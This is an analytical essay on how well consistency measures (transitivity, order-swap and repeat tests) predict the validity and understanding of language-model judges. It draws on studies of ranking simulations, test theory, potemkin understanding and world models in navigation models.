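Brocai and Becker argue that the usual coherence scores depend mainly on comparisons that hardly affect a ranking. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the log-probabilities of the two answers differ by the gap between the items' scores. If the scores are 0.1 apart, a good judge picks the better item only 52.5% of the time, so a wrong answer is unsurprising. If they are 3 apart, the correct answer is about 20 times as likely as the wrong one, so a wrong answer is strong evidence of a problem with the judge. A flip rate counts both errors equally, and most flips occur on close pairs.

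Errors on close pairs also tend to cancel out. Suppose two judges each compare every pair of 200 texts, and we rank the texts by their number of wins. One judge is wrong about every pair of texts at most 20 places apart in the true ranking, and the other is wrong about every pair at least 114 places apart. Both are right about all other pairs.

| Pairs the judge gets wrong | Share of all pairs | Resulting ranking |
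|---|---|---|
| At most 20 places apart | 19% | 158 texts in the middle in perfect order, with ties among the top 21 and the bottom 21 |
| At least 114 places apart | 19% | 26 texts in the middle in perfect order, with ties among the top 87 and the bottom 87 |

A text near the middle has 20 close neighbours above it and 20 below. The first judge wrongly gives it 20 wins and 20 losses, so its total number of wins stays the same. But the best texts have distant opponents only below them, so each of the second judge's errors takes a win away from them and gives it to one of the worst texts. The win totals of the two groups move closer together, and the differences within each group disappear.

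Brocai and Becker ran a less extreme simulation, in which every judge agreed with a simulated person on exactly 60% of pairs. The rankings became much worse as the disagreements moved from close pairs to distant ones. The effect was smaller when the judges were more accurate overall, because then all of them produced good rankings.

They then tested six small models on 200 school texts, which teachers had compared for ease of reading, and 200 student essays, which people had graded from 1 to 6. The models judged each pair in both orders, and they counted a changed answer as a tie. In the table, "close" pairs are the quarter with the smallest gaps between human scores, and "distant" pairs are the quarter with the largest. The first figure in each cell is for the school texts and the second is for the essays.

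| Judge | Same answer after a swap, close pairs | Same answer after a swap, distant pairs | Intransitive triplets | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% / 74% | 90% / 85% | 10.7% / 15.6% | 0.691 / 0.677 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% / 62% | 96% / 84% | 9.9% / 13.8% | 0.825 / 0.674 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 70% / 65% | 92% / 94% | 6.6% / 7.5% | 0.755 / 0.726 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 73% / 77% | 97% / 94% | 4.9% / 3.6% | 0.788 / 0.690 |
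| Gemma 3 4B | 9% / 19% | 46% / 53% | 27.2% / 29.3% | 0.676 / 0.668 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% / 78% | 96% / 95% | 7.8% / 5.8% | 0.830 / 0.735 |

The coherence scores correctly identified the smallest Gemma model as the worst judge, but they greatly exaggerated how much worse it was. Its rankings were the least accurate of the six on both sets. On the school texts, swapping the two texts changed its answer 78% of the time, and whenever its answer changed, it had picked the first text in both orders. More than a quarter of its triplets were intransitive. Yet its ranking of these texts was nearly as good as that of GPT-5.4 nano, which kept the same answer for 78% of pairs. Asking in both orders cancelled Gemma's preference for the first text, and its consistent answers on distant pairs were enough to put the texts roughly in order.

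Consistency on distant pairs had a rank correlation of 0.897 with ranking accuracy across the 12 combinations of model and data set. The correlation was 0.245 for consistency on close pairs and −0.608 for the share of intransitive triplets. Only the first correlation was statistically significant after correction for testing five measures. Brocai and Becker conclude that intransitivity is a weak signal for choosing a judge.

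I don't think 12 data points can support that conclusion. A correlation of −0.608 is fairly strong, and with so few points the true value could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about −0.9. Without the correction, the p-value would be about 0.04. The points are also not independent, since each model appears twice. Brocai and Becker acknowledge that their test could easily miss a moderate correlation, but argue that a measure this noisy has no practical use. But whether a correlation is significant depends on how many judges the study included, and a correlation of this size would be useful if it held up with more judges.

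The result for distant pairs is much firmer, but researchers still need labels to use it, because Brocai and Becker used the human scores to decide which pairs were distant. Someone who has those scores can compare the rankings directly, as Brocai and Becker recommend.

Their findings conflict less with SAGE's than they first appear to, because the two score different things. SAGE's labelled benchmarks score whether the judge picks the correct response, so an unstable answer can directly cause an error. Brocai and Becker score a whole ranking, in which each text's place depends on many comparisons. A hospital that wants a rough queue of 200 patients can tolerate a judge that gives inconsistent answers about patients who are close together in the queue. But if the hospital has to choose which of two similar patients gets the last bed, it depends on the judge's answer for that one pair. Brocai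 and Becker also expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve, for example in leaderboards of models with nearly equal performance.

### Why reliability limits validity but does not create it

Psychologists had a general rule for this long before language models. In classical test theory, the statistical theory behind many psychological tests, a score is the sum of a stable part and random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the stable part. Random error is unrelated to whatever the test is supposed to measure, so it weakens the correlation between the scores and any trusted measure:

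$$\text{observed correlation} = \sqrt{\text{reliability}} \times \text{correlation of the stable part}$$

A test with a reliability of 0.64 can't have a correlation above 0.8 with anything. Perfect reliability removes this limit, but the test may still measure the wrong thing. For example, a bathroom scale that always shows the same weight for the same person is perfectly reliable but nearly useless as a test of intelligence.

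For forced choices with a correct answer, we can derive a similar rule by counting. Suppose a judge answers every question twice and its two answers match with frequency *A*. Where they match, both are right or both are wrong. Where they differ, exactly one is right. The judge's accuracy must therefore lie in the range

$$\frac{1-A}{2} \;\le\; \text{accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1+A}{2}$$

If half the answers match, accuracy is between 25% and 75%, but if 99% match, it can be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%. The more consistent a judge is, the less we can infer about its accuracy from consistency alone. The same limits apply whether the second question repeats the first exactly or swaps the order of the options.

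Norman and colleagues call stability on identical repeats "necessary but insufficient" for a good judge, and their comparisons with trusted labels illustrate why. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ (kappa), which, like Krippendorff's α, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement by chance. We can calculate how well each consistency test predicts κ for the 17 models that took both tests:

| Rank correlation with κ | MT-Bench (human preferences) | JudgeBench (correctness) |
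|---|---|---|
| Stability on identical repeats | 0.02 | 0.37 |
| Rate of order flips | −0.83 | −0.89 |

Stability on identical repeats barely predicted which judges agreed with people, while a low rate of order flips predicted it very well. Qwen 3 8B, the most repeatable of the 17, ranked 19th of the study's 21 models in accuracy on JudgeBench. Minimax M2.7 ranked fifth, although it was the least repeatable on MT-Bench and one of the least repeatable on JudgeBench.

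This difference makes sense because swapping the order, unlike repeating an identical prompt, reveals a habit of favouring one position. When a correct answer exists, swapping also reveals errors. GPT-4o-mini changed its verdict on 38% of JudgeBench pairs after a swap, so at least 19% of its verdicts across both orders were wrong. In the separate test of accuracy, it was wrong on 32% of pairs. Order flips are therefore partly a direct count of errors. As with SAGE, differences in general ability probably explain some of the correlation too.

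A judge's rank also depends on the choice of trusted answer. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on human preferences (MT-Bench) but 20th on correctness (JudgeBench), while Minimax M2.7 came 17th on MT-Bench and fifth on JudgeBench. Validity always concerns a particular property, so a judge can predict human preferences well but still be poor at identifying correct answers.

(The κ values on MT-Bench look low, at 0.38 to 0.51, although the models matched people on about 80% to 85% of the pairs where people had a preference. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement. But with three equally likely verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of about 0.78. Much of the gap probably arises because κ also includes the pairs that people called ties.)

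### Judges that repeat their mistakes

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* compared the repeated scores of two small models with those of nine people, who rated the same 300 responses from 0 to 100. Llama 3 8B was more consistent across repeats, but its scores correlated less with the average human score (0.275) than Qwen 2.5 7B's did (0.340).

The confidence intervals for these correlations overlap widely, so they don't show that Qwen was better at putting the responses in order. The difference in the size of the errors is clearer. On average, Llama's scores were off by 28 points and Qwen's by 19, and Llama overrated the responses by 23 points. Overrating like this can repeat perfectly in every run. It also wouldn't affect a pairwise comparison, because adding 23 points to both responses leaves the winner unchanged. Two models are too few to show whether repeatable judges tend to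 be less accurate, but the study does show that a judge can be highly repeatable and still agree poorly with people, as both models did.

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce something that fits a description and then, in a separate prompt, to judge or use it. For example, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes the correct answer, then answers the new question. A model is consistent if its second response agrees with its first.

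More consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes in MedMistakes-Validated, a collection of medical errors by language models that physicians have confirmed. The data covered 440 combinations of a model and a medical concept, and the relationship held after adjusting for the models' accuracy on ordinary medical exam questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect consistency, an increase of 0.1 was associated with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

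The evidence for this pattern is weaker than one might expect from 440 observations, because it comes almost entirely from differences between the ten models. When Mancoridis and Hitzig compared concepts within the same model, they found no clear link (p = 0.66). The overall link was also much weaker without one of their 12 tests, in which a model writes an answer with incomplete reasoning and then endorses it. A model that approves of almost anything would look consistent on this test, and might also overlook gaps in its medical advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they have not fully separated this tendency from consistency.

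The study's measure is also quite different from the triplet and repeat tests, so the study doesn't show that transitive or repeatable judges make more mistakes. It is more relevant to systems in which a model checks its own work. If a model applies the same mistaken idea when writing and checking, the check adds no evidence that the work is correct.

### The items matter as well as the judge

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, warns against treating a reliability figure as a property of the judge alone. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers to science questions against ten-statement checklists. Zhu had assembled the answers from known statements, so the correct verdicts were certain. The model gave usable verdicts for 180 of the 210 answers, and 4.7% of those verdicts were wrong.

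Zhu then calculated the Kuder–Richardson coefficient (KR-20), a common measure of reliability that needs no answer key. It is high when answers that contain one statement on the checklist also tend to contain the others. KR-20 was 0.522 for the model's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct verdicts. Many researchers would consider 0.522 poor, but a judge that made no mistakes would have scored about the same, because the coefficient mostly reflected how Zhu had constructed the answers.

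In simulations with the same error rate, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 when the answers were similar in quality to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. Zhu therefore criticizes Choi and colleagues for treating a reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a model can't serve as a judge. They use a different measure of reliability, but it also depends on how much the judged samples vary.

The triplet and repeat tests avoid one of these problems, because an error-free judge gets a perfect score on both if no two items are exactly equal. But their results still depend on the items. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict on 7% of SAGE's easy pairs and 25% of its hard ones. Flip rates or violation rates from different sets of items therefore can't be compared directly, and a low rate may only mean that the items were easy to tell apart.

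Zhu argues that any claim about the judge itself requires either correct labels or a deliberate change in how the judge works, such as rewording its instructions. Rewording shows how much the verdicts depend on the instructions, but identifying the judge's errors requires labels. Checked against labels in Zhu's experiment, the model accepted 10.4% of the statements that were missing from an answer and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors.

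## Why a coherent judge may not understand what it compares

A judge can pass both the triplet test and the repeat test without reading the items. The argument has four steps:

1. If a judge passes both tests, its answers fit a single ordering, and it keeps to that ordering when someone asks again.
2. Any score that gives every item a different number produces such an ordering. Suppose the judge always picks the item with the higher score. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, then A scores higher than C, so there can't be a cycle. The scores don't depend on the occasion or on which item comes first, so repeats and swaps never change an answer.
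3. The score can measure quality, but it can also measure text length or position in the alphabet.
4. Passing both tests therefore doesn't show which property the judge tracks.

Any ranking can be written as a score, so if a judge does perfectly on both tests, some score would reproduce its answers, but the tests don't show which one.

### A judge that counts words

Suppose we give a program every pair from a set of five essays and ask which is better, and it always picks the longer one. A teacher ranks the same essays by quality.

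| Essay | Words | Program's rank | Teacher's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 750 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 600 | 3 | 1 |
| D | 450 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 300 | 5 | 2 |

The program's answers contain no circular triplets, so ζ is 1. It never changes an answer after a swap, and its ranking is the same in every run. But it agrees with the teacher on four of the ten pairs, fewer than the five expected from coin flips. There are 120 ways to rank five essays, and a program that followed any one of them would get the same perfect scores on these consistency tests.

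Asking for the judgment in a different form doesn't expose the program either. It can pick the shorter essay when asked which is worse, and give one point per ten words when asked for a score. It can even value each essay at one cent per word, so that A is worth $1.50 more than B, B $1.50 more than C, and A $3.00 more than C. These amounts add up exactly, which none of the six models that Ford and colleagues tested achieved.

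Editing the essays does reveal that the program ranks them by length. Essay C moves from third place to first if we add 400 words of filler, but it stays third if we replace its conclusion with nonsense of the same length.

### What understanding would look like in a judge's answers

"Understanding" is a vague word, but we can list some things that a judge who understood the essays should do.

| What the judge should do | How to test it | The word counter |
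|---|---|---|
| Change its answer when the relevant property changes enough | Damage an essay's argument without changing its length | Fails |
| Keep its answer when only something irrelevant changes | Add filler, or swap the two essays | Fails with filler, passes with swaps |
| Give matching answers to other forms of the question | Ask which essay is worse, or ask for scores | Passes |
| Agree with the facts | Compare its answers with a trusted key | Depends on whether the longer essays happen to be better |

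In triage, a researcher could lower one patient's oxygen level in the notes and check whether that patient moves up the queue, then change the patient's name and check that their place stays the same. These tests require agreement about what each edit should do, but not a correct ranking of all the patients.

Philosophers disagree about whether a judge that did all this would understand anything. In 1980, John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. He argued that even if the answers were flawless, the person wouldn't understand a word. Other philosophers focus on what happens inside the system. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) takes two conditions for representing part of the world from this literature. Something inside the system must have the same structure as that part of the world, and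 the system must use it to guide its behaviour. A researcher who sees only the answers can't confirm either condition directly, so the four tests in the table are best seen as evidence of understanding rather than a definition of it.

### Edits that should change the verdict

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested language models with edits that should change a verdict and edits that should not. The models judged whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Suppose the evidence supports the claim that a method may improve performance in one river basin. Widening the claim to all basins or strengthening it by removing "may" should change the verdict, but changing the formatting, word order or level of formality should not.

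Three people labelled 478 edited sentences without knowing which version was the original. The researchers kept only the edits whose intended effect a majority confirmed, which left 246 that changed the claim and 96 that were harmless. Each judge then graded the sentences, and the researchers set the cutoff for a changed verdict so that each judge kept its verdict on at least 90% of the harmless edits.

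| Judge | Verdict changed: harmless edit | Verdict changed: wider claim | Verdict changed: stronger claim | Agreement when grading again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 62.9% | 50.0% | 0.41 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9.4% | 47.4% | 42.3% | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 3.2% | 47.4% | 34.9% | 1.00 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 4.2% | 40.5% | 22.3% | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 9.4% | 36.2% | 14.0% | 0.68 |
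| GLM 4.7 Flash | 2.1% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 0.98 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.1% | 9.5% | 9.2% | 0.97 |

On average, the judges kept their verdicts on 94.5% of harmless edits, but changed them on only 31.9% of edits that changed the claim. A judge that gave every sentence the same grade would score 100% and 0%. All seven judges did better than that, changing their verdicts more often when the claim changed than when it didn't. But Llama 4 Scout came close to grading every sentence the same, and anyone who had tested it only for stability would have rated it among the best.

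The last column is a form of the repeat test. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the least repeatable of the seven and the most sensitive to real changes. This comparison is a little unfair to Haiku, because a judge that uses many different grades is less likely to give exactly the same one twice. GLM 4.7 Flash used so few grades that the researchers could find only two useful cutoffs for it.

The low sensitivity also depends partly on the cutoff. A judge may lower its grade slightly for an exaggerated claim, but not by enough to count as a changed verdict. Because some judges used few grades, the researchers couldn't hold them all to the same standard. Llama and GLM kept their verdicts on 98% of harmless edits, well above the required 90%, and a looser cutoff might have made them look more sensitive. All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the results may not apply to the strongest ones.

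Chen and colleagues had also planned to include harmless edits that made sentences longer, but they dropped them because their annotators couldn't agree on whether the added words changed the claim. The experiment therefore can't show directly whether padding would sway the judges. But the correlation between a sentence's length and its grade was only 0.03 to 0.11, so none of these judges was just counting words. Chen and colleagues also point out that Norman and colleagues found negligible length bias in all 21 of their judges, so the word counter, a thought experiment, doesn't describe a typical language model.

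### How well a rule can do without reading

Agreement with an answer key may not show that a judge understands the text, because a rule that ignores meaning can agree with the key surprisingly often. Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors using only surface features, such as length, punctuation and short strings of characters. They then tested these predictors against the labels of public data sets that researchers use to validate judges.

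The predictors picked the preferred response in 67.4% of pairs from MT-Bench, 62.4% from RewardBench, 62.4% from RewardBench 2 and 54.7% from RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%. (The abstract speaks of five sets, but the fifth, HelpSteer2, rates single responses, so it has no result for pairs.)

The models that Norman and colleagues tested matched people on about 80% to 85% of the MT-Bench pairs where people had a preference. A rule that involves no understanding can thus get about halfway from guessing to the level of a good judge. This doesn't mean that those models used surface features, or that the human votes were wrong. Longer answers may often be better, and people may simply like them. Chen and colleagues could not separate these explanations.

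RewardBench shows how hard it is to design a benchmark that doesn't reward such rules. It required the correct response to be no longer than the incorrect one, so that judges couldn't score well by preferring longer responses. As a result, a judge that always picks the shorter response is right 59.7% of the time, and one that always picks the longer is right 40.3% of the time. Both judges are perfectly coherent, even though they disagree about every pair.

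### Models that settled on one ordering of isotopes

Chawla and colleagues suggest that real models may produce something like an arbitrary ordering. In their half-life task, the models compared the 50 longest-lived isotopes from a random sample of 100. It took several orderings to fit the answers of four of the seven models, but only one to fit those of Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 4 31B and OLMo 3 7B. Their explanation is that models with partial knowledge get confused in several different ways, while models without any knowledge "collapse onto a single uninformative ranking".

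A model that knew nothing about half-lives could rank isotopes by atomic mass and never contradict itself. But the paper reports no accuracy figures for the isotope task, so the three models' rankings could also be right. On the city task, one ordering was also enough for Gemma 4, and its scores correlated strongly with the cities' actual populations. Qwen 2.5 14B needed several orderings and its scores correlated only weakly, so the model with one ordering was better informed on that task.

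The three models' answers about isotopes weren't fully coherent either, since all three violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than sampling error explains. OLMo had the largest excess of the six models for which the paper gives a figure. Comparing the three models' rankings with the true half-lives would show whether "uninformative" is the right word. The researchers had the true values, since they took the isotopes from an International Atomic Energy Agency database.

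### Defining a concept and using it

A judge can often explain what it is judging, but a model that correctly defines urgency may not compare patients by that definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models that define a concept correctly also use it correctly.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" starts from the question of why short exams work for people. Someone who wrongly believes that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to reveal the mistake. The paper calls a set of questions a keystone if only a person who understands the concept can answer all of them correctly. But a keystone for people may not work for language models, which can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would. A model that answers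 the keystone questions correctly but gets the concept wrong elsewhere has what the paper calls potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Russian legend.

The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. When a model defined a concept correctly, they then asked it to say whether something was an example of the concept, produce an example, and edit a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

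A separate experiment measured self-contradiction. Each model produced an example or a deliberate non-example of a concept, and in a new prompt it had to say which of the two its own text was. The table shows the share of wrong or contradictory answers. (The paper doubles the figures for self-contradiction and classification, so that guessing scores 1. The table undoes this, so guessing would give 50% in those two columns.)

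| Model | Contradicted itself | Wrong: classifying | Wrong: producing | Wrong: editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2% | 24% | 39% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 27% | 41% | 43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 29% | 38% | 36% |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 7% | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 29% | 43% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 32% | 27% | 38% | 35% |

DeepSeek-R1 almost never contradicted itself about its own examples, but it failed more than half of the editing tasks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted itself in nearly a third of cases but was the best of the seven models at producing and editing examples. Seven models are too few to conclude that coherent models are worse at using concepts, but these results show that a coherent model can still use them incorrectly.

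*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people also memorize definitions they can't apply. It rightly criticizes the lack of a human baseline. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but they didn't measure how often people fail the same tasks, so their study can't show that models differ from people in this respect. The study does show that a correct definition is weak evidence of correct use, so a judge that explains its criterion well may still misapply it.

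The seven models are now old, but later ones have shown similar gaps. *TempoBench* (2025) tests whether models can simulate a system step by step and whether they can identify what caused an outcome. Every frontier model got at least 75% of the simulation steps right, and the best got 96%. But when the models listed the conditions that had caused an outcome, no model's list was more than about 66% correct.

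Failing such a test doesn't always mean that a model lacks understanding, because the test itself may be wrong. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts audited model answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and found that benchmark errors accounted for 63% of the cases. After corrections, GPT-5.6 Sol solved more than 90% of the problems on every benchmark when it had four attempts. Some potemkins could also result from errors in the test. For the psychology concepts, for instance, the classifications treated as correct were experts' opinions about Reddit posts.

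### The taxi model and its map

The same question arises in an experiment on navigation, where researchers can look inside the model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language models on directions for taxi rides through Manhattan. The models saw only a start, a destination and a series of turns, without a map. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal. One model, trained on shortest routes, found the shortest route 97% of the time.

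Vafa and colleagues use a simplified game of Connect Four to explain why legal turns are weak evidence. Players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They therefore used two harder tests, much like the paired edits. The first checked whether the model allowed the same onward turns after two routes that led to the same intersection and had the same destination. The second checked whether it allowed different turns after routes that led to different places. The shortest-route model did poorly on both. It also handled detours badly. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%, and when they replaced 10%, it fell to 8%.

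A second model, trained on random walks through the city, handled detours much better. But when the researchers tried to reconstruct a map from its routes, they got impossible streets and flyovers above other roads. They concluded that the models had not recovered the true map of the city, even though the models' directions were nearly always right.

Beckmann and colleagues later examined the random-walk model's internal activations and came to a different conclusion. They could identify which intersection the taxi had reached with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections, and which intersection each street leads to in 89% of cases. To test whether the model used this map, they replaced its internal record of the taxi's position with the record for a different intersection, one move from the destination. The model then made the correct move from the new position in 93% of 200 test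 cases, compared with none without the change.

The impossible streets had a different cause. On long rides, when the destination was still far away, the model sometimes tracked its position incorrectly and made a turn that was legal somewhere else. When the researchers strengthened its record of the correct position, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

In the shortest-route model, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read off the positions of only 13% of intersections and recover the destinations of only 24% of streets, though the model might store its map in a form their methods can't read. So the original conclusion still seems right for this model, which had the most impressive routes, but not for the one whose reconstructed map became the best-known illustration of the problem.

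For judges, this means that answers alone can make a model's understanding look better or worse than it is. One model gave excellent directions on ordinary routes despite having a poor map, while another had a good map but produced routes that made no sense on any map. GPT-4 is a less certain example, because nobody has looked inside it in the same way. In the study by Vafa and colleagues, it solved every seating puzzle in a set. But when two sets of clues left the same seating plans open, it often gave inconsistent answers about which further clues were possible.

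### Ruling out simple rules

The argument from arbitrary scores shows only that a coherent judge could be following an irrelevant rule. Language models learn from text people wrote, so they are more likely to pick up an ordering that means something to people than a random one. More coherent models have also tended to be more accurate, at least when the models differed widely in ability.

We can also test a suspected rule without an answer key. To check whether a judge favors longer essays, we can rank the essays by length and compute Kendall's τ between that ranking and the judge's. If τ is near zero, length is not the main basis of its judgments, though it could still decide close pairs. Varying the items and formats makes it harder for any simple rule to explain the answers. A preference for long texts might explain a judge's ranking of essays, but not its ranking of cities by population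 when the prompt contains only their names.

This method can exclude only the rules that someone thinks to test, and it can't separate two properties that go together in all the items. If nurses write longer notes about sicker patients, a judge that tracks note length and a judge that tracks urgency will produce similar rankings. To tell them apart, the researcher needs some patients with serious conditions and short notes, and others with minor conditions and long notes. RM-Bench follows this approach by writing the responses in each pair in three styles and comparing them in every combination. This may be why surface features did little better than chance on it.

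Wolfram and Schein found that GPT-4o repeated its factual mistakes across wordings and languages, which is some evidence that it has an internal picture of the world, though a wrong one. But the word counter also repeats its mistakes, so stability alone isn't enough. The test is whether a simpler rule could have produced the same mistakes. Counting words can explain why a judge keeps preferring a weak long essay, but not why a model keeps giving the same wrong birth year.

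### Judges that understand and still contradict themselves

Incoherence doesn't prove a lack of understanding either. An experienced doctor may waver over which of two almost equally ill patients is sicker, and enough close pairs will produce some cycles. Careful judges can also produce cycles when they apply several sensible criteria. For example, an editor who prefers whichever of two essays is better on at least two of three criteria can prefer essay A to B, B to C, and C to A.

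| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | A | B | C |
| Evidence | B | C | A |
| Originality | C | A | B |

The editor has read every essay closely and applied the same rule each time, but still prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, as in the voting paradox. The editor's ζ is therefore 0. The word counter would score 1 on the same essays, so anyone choosing between the two by coherence would pick the word counter.

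Paired edits would better test whether a judge understands what it compares. If someone removed the evidence from essay B, it would fall behind C on evidence as well as originality, and the editor would switch from B to C. If someone halved a patient's oxygen level, the doctor would stop wavering. The word counter's answers would change only if the edits changed which text was longer.
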